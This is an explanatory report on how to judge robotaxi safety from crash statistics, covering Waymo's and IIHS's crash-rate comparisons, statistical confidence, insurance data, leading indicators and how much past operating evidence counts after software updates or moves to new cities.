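Robotaxis probably have the largest public record of any autonomous system that works among people without supervision. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with no human driver in the car. By the company's count, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Such percentages can change a great deal depending on which crashes analysts count and which human drivers they use for comparison.

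### How to compare crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, which for cars usually means miles driven. American operators have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, while other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can calculate a reliable rate only for Waymo.

Robotaxi and human crashes then need to be counted in the same unit. Police statistics often count crashes, while an operator counts how many of its own vehicles crashed. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

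Differences in reporting rules affect comparisons with human drivers even more. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to report crashes under its Standing General Order. At first, operators had to report even contact that did almost no damage. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and they fail to report many of those crashes.

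*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) shows how much comparisons with human drivers depend on which crashes are counted. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In their sample, driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes in about 50 million miles from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate appears almost twice as high. But the researchers judged that an ordinary person might have reported only 64 of the 372 crashes to the police. Counting only those gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

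Since NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, a crash without injury and with less than $1,000 of damage must be reported only if the automated car crashed alone or struck something. No records of human drivers' crashes follow that rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing its total number of crashes with a human benchmark. The new rule also reduces how many crashes must be reported, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had improved.

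Finally, the benchmark crash rate has to come from the area where the robotaxis drive. Human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles where Waymo drives in San Francisco, and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo calculates its benchmark from police and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

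NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, so those comparisons, if anything, favour the human drivers.

Waymo's researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

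### Three serious crashes

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94.82% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

A confidence interval covers the long-run averages that could plausibly have produced three crashes. An average of 8.8 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 0.62 would produce three or more just as rarely. Dividing both by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, so the data are consistent with a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

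Even the lower end is a very large improvement, but a few cases could change the exact percentage. Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from police reports, and it marks a case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. In its previous release, which covered 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 94% and 47 fewer serious crashes, which also implies that its cars had three. The reduction rose to 95% because the cars drove another 51 million miles without a fourth serious crash.

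The figures for single cities are weaker still. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, meaning it had none in either city. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence there. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and drivers no safer than average would have had none about 15% of the time.

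The interval also covers only random variation. It is valid only if the benchmark is right and one crash does not make another more likely. The second condition is doubtful for a fleet in which every car runs the same software.

### Why the total does not settle the risk of death

The 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's zero-failure test requires, but that test allows no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes one death in the federal records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car struck and killed the rider. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths that the other driver caused. With one death, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national human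 rate of 1.09.

Waymo compares more favourably with a local benchmark. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over the miles they drove. Drivers no safer than average would have had one or none about 2% of the time, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. Against the national rate, which predicts about three deaths, one or none would not be unusual. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of benchmark and on a single crash. The local benchmark also includes faster roads than most of those Waymo uses.

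Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. It instead cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like any simulation, this one provides little evidence about new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

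The field record may show within a few years that robotaxis have a lower death rate than the national rate, but only if the difference is large. If their rate is 80% lower, about 800 million miles would give a 90% chance of showing that they are safer. At the current 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach that total in about two and a half years. Showing a 20% improvement at that pace would take over 50 years by Kalra and Paddock's figures.

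### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's claims with a different method. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, leaving 977 incidents, then dropped those that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without an actual crash. That left 736 crashes of automated cars from all companies. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted "maybe" cases as reportable, which makes the robotaxis look less safe.

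Waymo's overall rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes, and the data are consistent with anything from an 87% reduction to almost four times the human rate.

A Waymo spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study confirms the company's own analyses. The study's and Waymo's overall percentages for injury crashes agree closely, but the underlying rates are very different.

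| Injury crashes per million miles | Robotaxis, company data to June 2026 | Human benchmark, company data | Reduction | Robotaxis, IIHS data for 2021–2024 | Human benchmark, IIHS data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

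For San Francisco, the human benchmark is five times as high in Waymo's data as in the IIHS data. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars work and adds an estimate of unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area and count only crashes that police recorded. Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets its cars use, but it depends on a national estimate of under-reporting that may not hold in San Francisco. Waymo's method also counts more of the robotaxis' minor injuries, so each method treats humans and robotaxis consistently. Both methods find a reduction of more than half in every city in the table. Because their weaknesses are so different, this agreement is better evidence than either percentage alone.

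Underreporting probably also helps explain why the overall reduction in San Francisco is small. Waymo notes that California police records systematically miss crashes that damage only property, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

Reading crash descriptions has a weakness, because the operators write them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar reasonable-person test. Among crashes for which the federal file named a police agency, the test labelled 46% as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues believe that their own count errs on the high side. But their percentages imply that police had some involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, while they counted 159 as possibly reportable. Raising Waymo's rate in the same proportion would still leave a reduction of about 64%.

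Differences in roads could also explain some of the gap. Almost half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways, but they had no mileage data broken down by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from slower streets.

The other large gap is mileage data from other companies. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, had 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes, 38 of them in 2023. It stopped driverless operation that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise did not publish enough mileage data for outsiders to tell whether its crash rate was high. If companies with good records are more willing to publish, the public evidence makes robotaxis in general look safer than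 they are.

### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on how an operator describes a crash. Waymo summarises two studies it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. In the first, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. By the zero-failure bound, the absence of injury claims rules out only rates above about 0.8 per million miles. The second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Liability claims leave out many crashes that were plainly someone else's fault, so they are a better measure of the harm the cars cause than of how often people get hurt around them.

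Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, which avoids the problem of missing mileage and makes it possible to include every operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio is 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common by definition.

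A smaller share does not prove a lower rate, since some other kind of crash might have become more common. A language model classified the crashes, and its labels matched the federal file's own crash-type data only 74% of the time. The labels also reflected the operators' point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore took the rear-end result from the contact data.

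In Teoh and colleagues' data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. The rates therefore do not show that Waymo's cars avoid hitting others by braking too readily and being rear-ended instead.

### A better driver or a newer car

Critics object to comparing robotaxis with average drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that comparing new cars full of sensors with old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Koopman and Widen made a similar argument about the source of an improvement.

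Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is today, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites the larger Swiss Re study, which included a separate comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. The study's two sets of figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had only about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so a newer vehicle accounts for little of the gap. The types of crashes avoided also suggest this, because emergency braking mostly prevents rear-end crashes, while Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from its benchmark.

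This answers the objection about old cars better than the one about bad drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below the human rate does not by itself make a system safe, because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving. A careful driver who switches to a robotaxi reduces their crash risk by less than 82%, and nobody has the data to say how much less.

About half of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in injuries per crash between automated and human-driven cars. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in harm, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment.

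The crash rate per vehicle mile also counts miles driven without a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles empty. If every passenger mile needs one empty mile, the cars have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger miles, about 64% fewer than people driving themselves at Waymo's benchmark rate of 3.77. The cars would still prevent injuries, but fewer than the rate per vehicle mile suggests.

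### What an average hides

According to Infobae, Koopman also warns that summary dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A fleet can have a low average incident rate even if all its cars share a specific fault.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted how it would move. Two months later, Waymo recalled the software, in practice by updating every car. Cars running the same software will repeat an unusual mistake whenever they are in the same situation, whereas two human drivers would be unlikely to make it one after the other.

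In December 2025, Waymo issued another recall because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The Austin school district had counted at least 19 cases. None caused an injury, so the injury rate doesn't include them, even though the rule against passing a stopped school bus exists to prevent some of the worst crashes a car can cause. Teoh and colleagues mention a separate case in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating that crash.

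The average leaves out some problems. Tucson.com reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so freeway driving doesn't affect the 95% figure. Waymo also suspended service in Atlanta when its cars couldn't handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Suspending service in a flood may well prevent crashes, but the crash rate then reflects the decision to stop as well as the driving.

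Averages over many crashes can also hide a higher risk to one group. In the IIHS data, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles. That rate is 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high, so these data cannot show whether cyclists were safer. Operators also have to report very minor contact with cyclists, which makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. Waymo's later data show nine injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, which is much better evidence of an improvement.

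### Warnings that come before crashes

A leading indicator is a frequent, measurable event, such as a near miss or a broken assumption, that gives early warning of rare harm. Waymo's freeway pause shows how one can work. The company stopped the service because of how its cars behaved around construction sites, rather than waiting for people to get hurt and the injury rate to rise. At the time, federal records contained no crash of its cars in Phoenix connected with freeway construction.

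An indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, and a count of crashes predicts it poorly. Infobae cites 797 federal crash reports for Waymo in six months, but in 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo has reported, the impact changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour. The type of crash and the speed of the automated car are more informative. In the IIHS study, 72% of side-impact crashes and 83% of head-on crashes were possibly serious enough to report, compared with 7% of reversing crashes. The share of such crashes rose from 14% when the automated car was standing still to 55% when it was travelling at 45 miles per hour or more. A near miss at high speed in an intersection therefore deserves far more attention than a minor scrape while reversing.

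Waymo's record allows a rough test of whether minor harm predicts serious harm. By its benchmarks, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, so at the human ratio they would have had about ten serious ones. They had three. If the ratio were the same for Waymo's cars, a count that low would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

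In this case the indicator was too pessimistic, perhaps because almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, which tend to be mild, and because many of the cars were empty. It could be too optimistic for a different system. Software that avoids small bumps very well but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian would have few minor crashes for every death. An operator who relies on an indicator therefore has to check how it relates to harm for that system, and can't substitute a ratio measured on human drivers. Nobody can yet do this check for deaths, because too few have occurred.

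### How much detail a log needs

A warning also loses much of its value if the log does not record what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much is lost for a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. In their illustrative case, an assessor is 90% confident before operation that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in nine billion. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference, because there are no failures to classify.

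Suppose the monitor then fails once, after about 900 billion safe decisions. If the log records only that a failure occurred, about 10 billion more safe decisions bring the assessor back to 95% confidence in the original claim. If the log also records the type of failure, an equally cautious assessor needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. That figure assumes the assessor can argue that neither type of failure is rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions, and without such an argument no amount of further safe operation can restore 95% confidence.

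An assessor who knows the type of a failure needs more evidence than one who knows only that a failure occurred, because the type can make the failure much more surprising. Suppose a good monitor fails on two decisions in a million. If the log records only a failure, a good monitor could easily have produced it. If the log records a missed danger, a sceptic may suppose that a good monitor fails almost entirely by braking for nothing, and misses a danger only once in a billion decisions. A good monitor is then 2,000 times less likely to have produced the recorded failure. The sceptic may be wrong, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule this out. An assessor who uses a log that omits the type never considers this possibility, and so reaches a conclusion that looks cautious but is too optimistic.

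When the failure types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and reporting the worst. For two failures, the combinations are two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. This again guarantees a cautious result, but the claim is much weaker, and the method assumes that the number of failures is correct.

The federal crash files have similar gaps. They list the worst injury in a crash but not the number of people hurt, and they do not distinguish a remote worker who drives the car from one who only advises it. Operators have redacted some descriptions in full. Teoh and colleagues ask NHTSA to add standard codes for damage and crash type, and to require monthly mileage for each place and mode of operation. Their method of reading every description cannot keep up as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash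 less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

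## Carrying evidence over to a new version or a new place

Waymo's total of 271 million driverless miles is that large only because it combines miles from five areas and more than one version of its software. Strictly speaking, a software update, a retrained model, a new city or a new season changes what the earlier miles are evidence about. But if no evidence carried over after such changes, a fleet that kept improving and expanding would never have more than a few weeks of evidence. Someone therefore has to decide how much the earlier evidence should count after a change.

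### Keeping everything or starting again

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao note in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) that assessors often count either all of the old record or none of it. Suppose a taxi has met 3,000 demands safely, and an update then introduces a fault that makes it fail on one demand in 200. The new version has a 61% chance of meeting its first 100 demands without failing. If it does, an assessor who counts all of the old record would have 3,100 safe demands and would claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about one in 1,000, a fifth of the true rate.

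An assessor who starts again would count only the last 100 demands and could claim only that the failure rate is below 3%. That caution is right for this update. But if the update had only changed the colour of a button on the passengers' screen, starting again would discard 3,000 good demands for no reason.

Safety standards tend to require new evidence when a system or its conditions of use change. They accept past operation as "proven in use" evidence, but Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 does so only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. A fleet with weekly updates could rarely meet these conditions. Salako and his co-authors consider the rule too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old record is still relevant after a change, but it should count for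 less, and it is difficult to determine how much less.

The rule does guard against a real danger. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform, the unit that tracks the rocket's motion, from Ariane 4. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) cite this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* as a famous case in which engineers wrongly believed that a new environment was no more demanding than the old one.

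Other rules allow the new system to differ from the old one but require a comparison of the two. French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before, and American regulators apply a similar test to medical devices (covered in a later section). None of these rules specifies how much a judgement of "no worse" should reduce testing of the new system.

### The "no worse than before" method

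Littlewood and his co-authors address that question for cases such as a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system with a new one built to the same requirements. The assessor states a probability that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. The prior must now cover pairs of failure rates, one for each system, making it a joint prior. Conservative Bayesian inference then works as before, using the least favourable joint prior that fits the stated beliefs.

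In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst average failure rate consistent with these beliefs is 11% for the new system, because they allow an 11% chance that it fails on every demand. Ten demands without failure bring this rate down to 0.5%, and 1,000 bring it down to about one in 960. Further testing cannot bring it below one in 1,000, because the old system may fail that often and the new one may be just as bad. Getting a lower rate requires a stronger belief about the old system. If the assessor is 50% sure that the old system has no faults, 10,000 demands on the new system without failure support an average of one failure in 27,000.

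Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In another of their examples, the old system's failure rate is uncertain but averages one in 1,000. After 100,000 safe demands on the new system, this prior gives an average rate of about one in 112,000, while the least favourable answer is one in 38,000. The prior does not account for the possibility that the old system was bad and the new one is slightly better. The new system could then pass the tests that would have exposed the old one, and still be unsafe.

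The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue there in spring and summer. For each half of the year, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car is no less safe in summer than in winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The car's failure rate in summer is required to be at most one in 1,000.

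With 200 safe summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported confidence that the car meets the requirement is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. An estimated 120 summer scenarios can be replaced by 1,000 winter ones.

The paper omits the proof, and its percentages look too high for a least favourable case. The joint prior in the table below fits all the stated beliefs and gives lower percentages. Bayes' theorem weights each row by (1 − a)ᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ, where a is the failure rate and m the number of safe scenarios in winter, and b and n are the same quantities for summer.

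| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior probability | Probability after 1,000 safe winter scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 82% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Almost zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Almost 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |

After another 200 safe summer scenarios, confidence reaches about 85%, compared with 83% from the summer scenarios alone. Under this prior, 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 160 summer ones. The exact figures are doubtful, but each of the old winter scenarios still counts for less than a fifth as much as a summer one.

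### Why the old record stops helping

The table also shows why the benefit levels off. A long winter record would probably have revealed a car that is unsafe in both seasons, so the probability of that falls from 10% to 5%. But winter driving cannot reveal that a car that is excellent in winter is unsafe in summer. The probability of that combination rises from 10% to 13% because the record makes other possibilities less likely.

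Beyond a certain point, more winter evidence reduces confidence in the summer car. Under this prior, the benefit peaks at about 2,200 safe winter scenarios, which are worth about 260 summer ones. After that, a record without failures becomes less and less likely even for a car that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and it increasingly favours the third row. After about 5,600 safe winter scenarios, the assessor would have less confidence in the summer car than with no winter record at all.

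Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended their example of a driverless car to a second city or a new software version. In that example, an assessor who started out 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers could be 95% confident, after 69 million miles without a death, that it was at least as safe as they are. The number of further miles needed after the change depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that the change did no harm.

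| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% adds 19 million miles of testing. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. The old version needed only 69 million miles because the assessor had good reason to believe in its design. The stated beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence that the new version meets the same goal, so testing it without the old record would take about 194 million miles. The old version's 69 million miles reduce that by only about a tenth.

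If an assessor is 90% sure overall that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version could still be worse exactly when the old one was excellent, and this is always the case under the least favourable prior. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) therefore uses a stronger belief, called unconditional improvement, in which the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's failure rate turns out to be.

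With this belief, an assessor who learns that the old version was excellent is still 90% confident that the new one is at least as good, so more old evidence never lowers confidence in the new version. Without new evidence, however, confidence can only approach 90% as the old record grows. The longest possible record turns the belief in improvement into an ordinary prior for the new version. If the old record supports a rate of one in 10,000 and the limit is one in 1,000, the new version still needs about 830 safe demands of its own before confidence reaches 95%.

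### How insurers weigh old and new records

Insurers have long had to set prices for customers with short records. Their standard method, credibility weighting, averages a customer's own record with the record of the whole group. The customer's own record gets the weight

Z = w/(w + K)

where w is the amount of exposure, such as miles driven. K is the random variation within each customer's record divided by the variation between customers. If customers differ a lot, K is small and a short record of one's own soon counts for more than the group's.

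*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies this to Waymo's cities. The data are 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix had 2.90 reported crashes per million miles, and the average for all four cities was 5.59. With about 47 million miles, the Phoenix record gets a weight of 0.455, so the blended estimate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or 4.37. These figures imply that K is about 56 million miles, which is how far the cars must drive in a city before its own record counts for half. Austin, with 7 million miles, gets a weight of 0.115, so blending lowers its estimated rate from 10.15 to 6.12.

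A city where the cars have never driven gets a weight of zero, so the formula gives it the average of the other cities. Jang tries to improve on this by measuring how similar cities are in their roads, land use, population and past crashes. By this measure, Boston is most like San Francisco, and Denver is most like Austin. The estimate for a new city is then based mostly on the cities it resembles.

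The idea is sensible, but the results so far are weak. When Jang hid each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, the similarity measure did no better than a simpler model that treats the cities as interchangeable. A simulation suggests that showing an advantage reliably would take about twelve cities. The model also predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, with an interval from 0.14 to 8.3, although San Francisco had 6.98 and no city had fewer than 2.90. The prediction is probably low because it leaves out the effect of the software version used for nearly all the driving, an effect that raises the model's crash rate about sixfold. About 99% of the crash records carry the same version label, so these data provide almost no evidence about the effect of updates.

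Credibility weighting also differs from the "no worse" method in that it gives a best estimate rather than a lower limit on confidence. An insurer who charges too little in Austin can break even by charging too much in Phoenix, but a safety regulator cannot offset extra injuries in Austin in the same way. Pulling Austin's rate towards the average may also hide a real local problem, as pooling may have done for one of the Stryker variants. For safety, the weighted estimate is therefore more useful for planning how much to test in a new city than for deciding that the city needs no test.

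### What can justify "no worse"

The "no worse" method depends entirely on the assessor's confidence in the comparison. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in industry where anyone had quantified that confidence. Some kinds of change justify much more confidence than others.

Adding an independent safety monitor is one of the changes for which evidence from the old version carries over best. If the monitor can only make the car stop when it would otherwise have continued, and stopping is safe, the new version fails only in situations where the old one failed too. That holds whatever the old failure rate was, so it supports the stronger belief in unconditional improvement. Some doubt remains, because added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe.

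Fixing a known fault is a weaker reason for confidence in the new version, since fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues would base that confidence on how often fixes have made similar systems less reliable. Replacing a part with one that meets its specification more reliably can also make the whole system less safe, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs.

The weakest of these grounds is a better development method. It shows that systems built the new way are usually more reliable than those built the old way, but this particular old system may have been unusually good, or the new one unusually bad. This kind of claim leads to the odd results above, in which a better old record eventually lowers confidence in the new system.

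For a new place or season, assessors can compare how often each kind of scenario occurs. Suppose the car in the winter example fails in one in 1,000 adverse scenarios and one in 100,000 ordinary ones. If 14% of scenarios are adverse in winter and 9% in summer, the car fails about once in 6,700 winter scenarios and once in 10,100 summer ones. This comparison works only if each kind of scenario is equally hard for the car in both seasons. If low sun impaired the cameras and made the car twice as likely to fail in adverse summer scenarios, it would fail about once in 5,300 summer scenarios, more often than in winter. An assessor who only counted adverse scenarios would wrongly conclude that the car was safer in summer.

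Testers usually check a new version with regression tests, which repeat old tests to make sure the system can still do what it could before. Porter and colleagues would include these whenever testers measure how quickly a system can learn a new skill, because a system can gain one skill and lose another. Regression tests are good at catching large losses. If the new version passes 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from those it will meet, the zero-failure bound supports an upper limit of about one failure in 1,000 scenarios. But if the old version failed in one in 100,000, the new one could be 50 times worse and still pass such a test 22% of the time. The test provides even weaker evidence if the developer trained the system on the same scenarios.

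Limiting the size of the change helps more. If two versions act identically on all but one demand in 10,000, the new one's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most one in 10,000, because it can add failures only where it acts differently. Testers can check how often the versions differ by running both on recorded demands, without deciding which actions were correct. About 30,000 demands with no difference would support the one-in-10,000 limit with 95% confidence. This method suits small corrections to ordinary code. A retrained model may act slightly differently on almost every demand, and then someone has to judge which differences matter.

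A developer can also cite its past updates as evidence that a new one is safe. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for past projects, 98 consecutive harmless updates would justify 99% confidence in the next one. A company that updates weekly could reach 98 in under two years. However, a week of driving is too short to show that an update caused no rare failures, and a series of small fixes is weak evidence that a complete retraining will be safe.

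### Systems that learn while in use

Some systems could keep learning during operation, so their behaviour would change without anyone releasing an update. Such a system might never meet two demands in exactly the same state. If each vehicle in a fleet learned from its own experience, the vehicles' behaviour would diverge, and the record of one would become weaker evidence about the others.

Porter and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses recommended in 2020 that the US Department of Defense not pursue "continuous learning" systems for the time being. They call the name misleading because these systems change continuously, and a change may be an improvement, a setback or of no consequence. Testers would have to check continuously that each change was an improvement and that the system had kept its earlier skills.

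Another objection is that systems that learn in the field would probably learn too slowly to be useful. OpenAI's video-game bots needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level that takes a person about 10,000 hours, or nearly 9,000 times as much practice. Simulated games can run much faster than real time, but a vehicle in the field cannot. The objection depends on the learning methods of the time, and better methods would weaken it. But faster learning would make the testing problem worse, because the system would move away from its tested state sooner.

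Their alternative is to let systems record new situations without learning from them on the spot. Developers then check the recordings, retrain the model periodically and test the new version before releasing it to the whole fleet. The system adapts more slowly, but each version stays fixed long enough to build a safety record. The fleet also shares what any one vehicle has encountered.

If a programme insists on continuous learning, one proposal is to recertify the systems at several levels, as armed forces do with people. The unit that uses the system would regularly run simple checks that critical behaviours were still within set limits. An expert at battalion level would run more detailed checks less often. From time to time, the programme would return all the systems to a single, formally tested version. Between these resets, the simple checks could catch a large change in behaviour,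 but they would be too small to detect a rise in rare failures.

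## What past incremental approvals show

Regulators have approved machines in steps for decades, and each time they had to decide how much a good record at one step justified approving the next. Some of these programmes worked well. In others, regulators approved steps before the evidence supported them, or people treated warning signs as proof of safety.

### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

American rules long required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their one-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended this limit to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute route. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*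 (2007), which turned the earlier guidance into regulation, sets out what each step required.

Both the aircraft and the airline had to qualify. An aircraft model with a particular engine normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide. For 120-minute routes, its engines could shut down in flight no more than about once per 20,000 engine-hours (0.05 per 1,000), and for 180-minute routes, no more than once per 50,000. An airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and a year on those before flying 180-minute ones. The FAA's rules still included the 250,000-hour requirement and the shutdown limit for 120-minute routes in September 2026.

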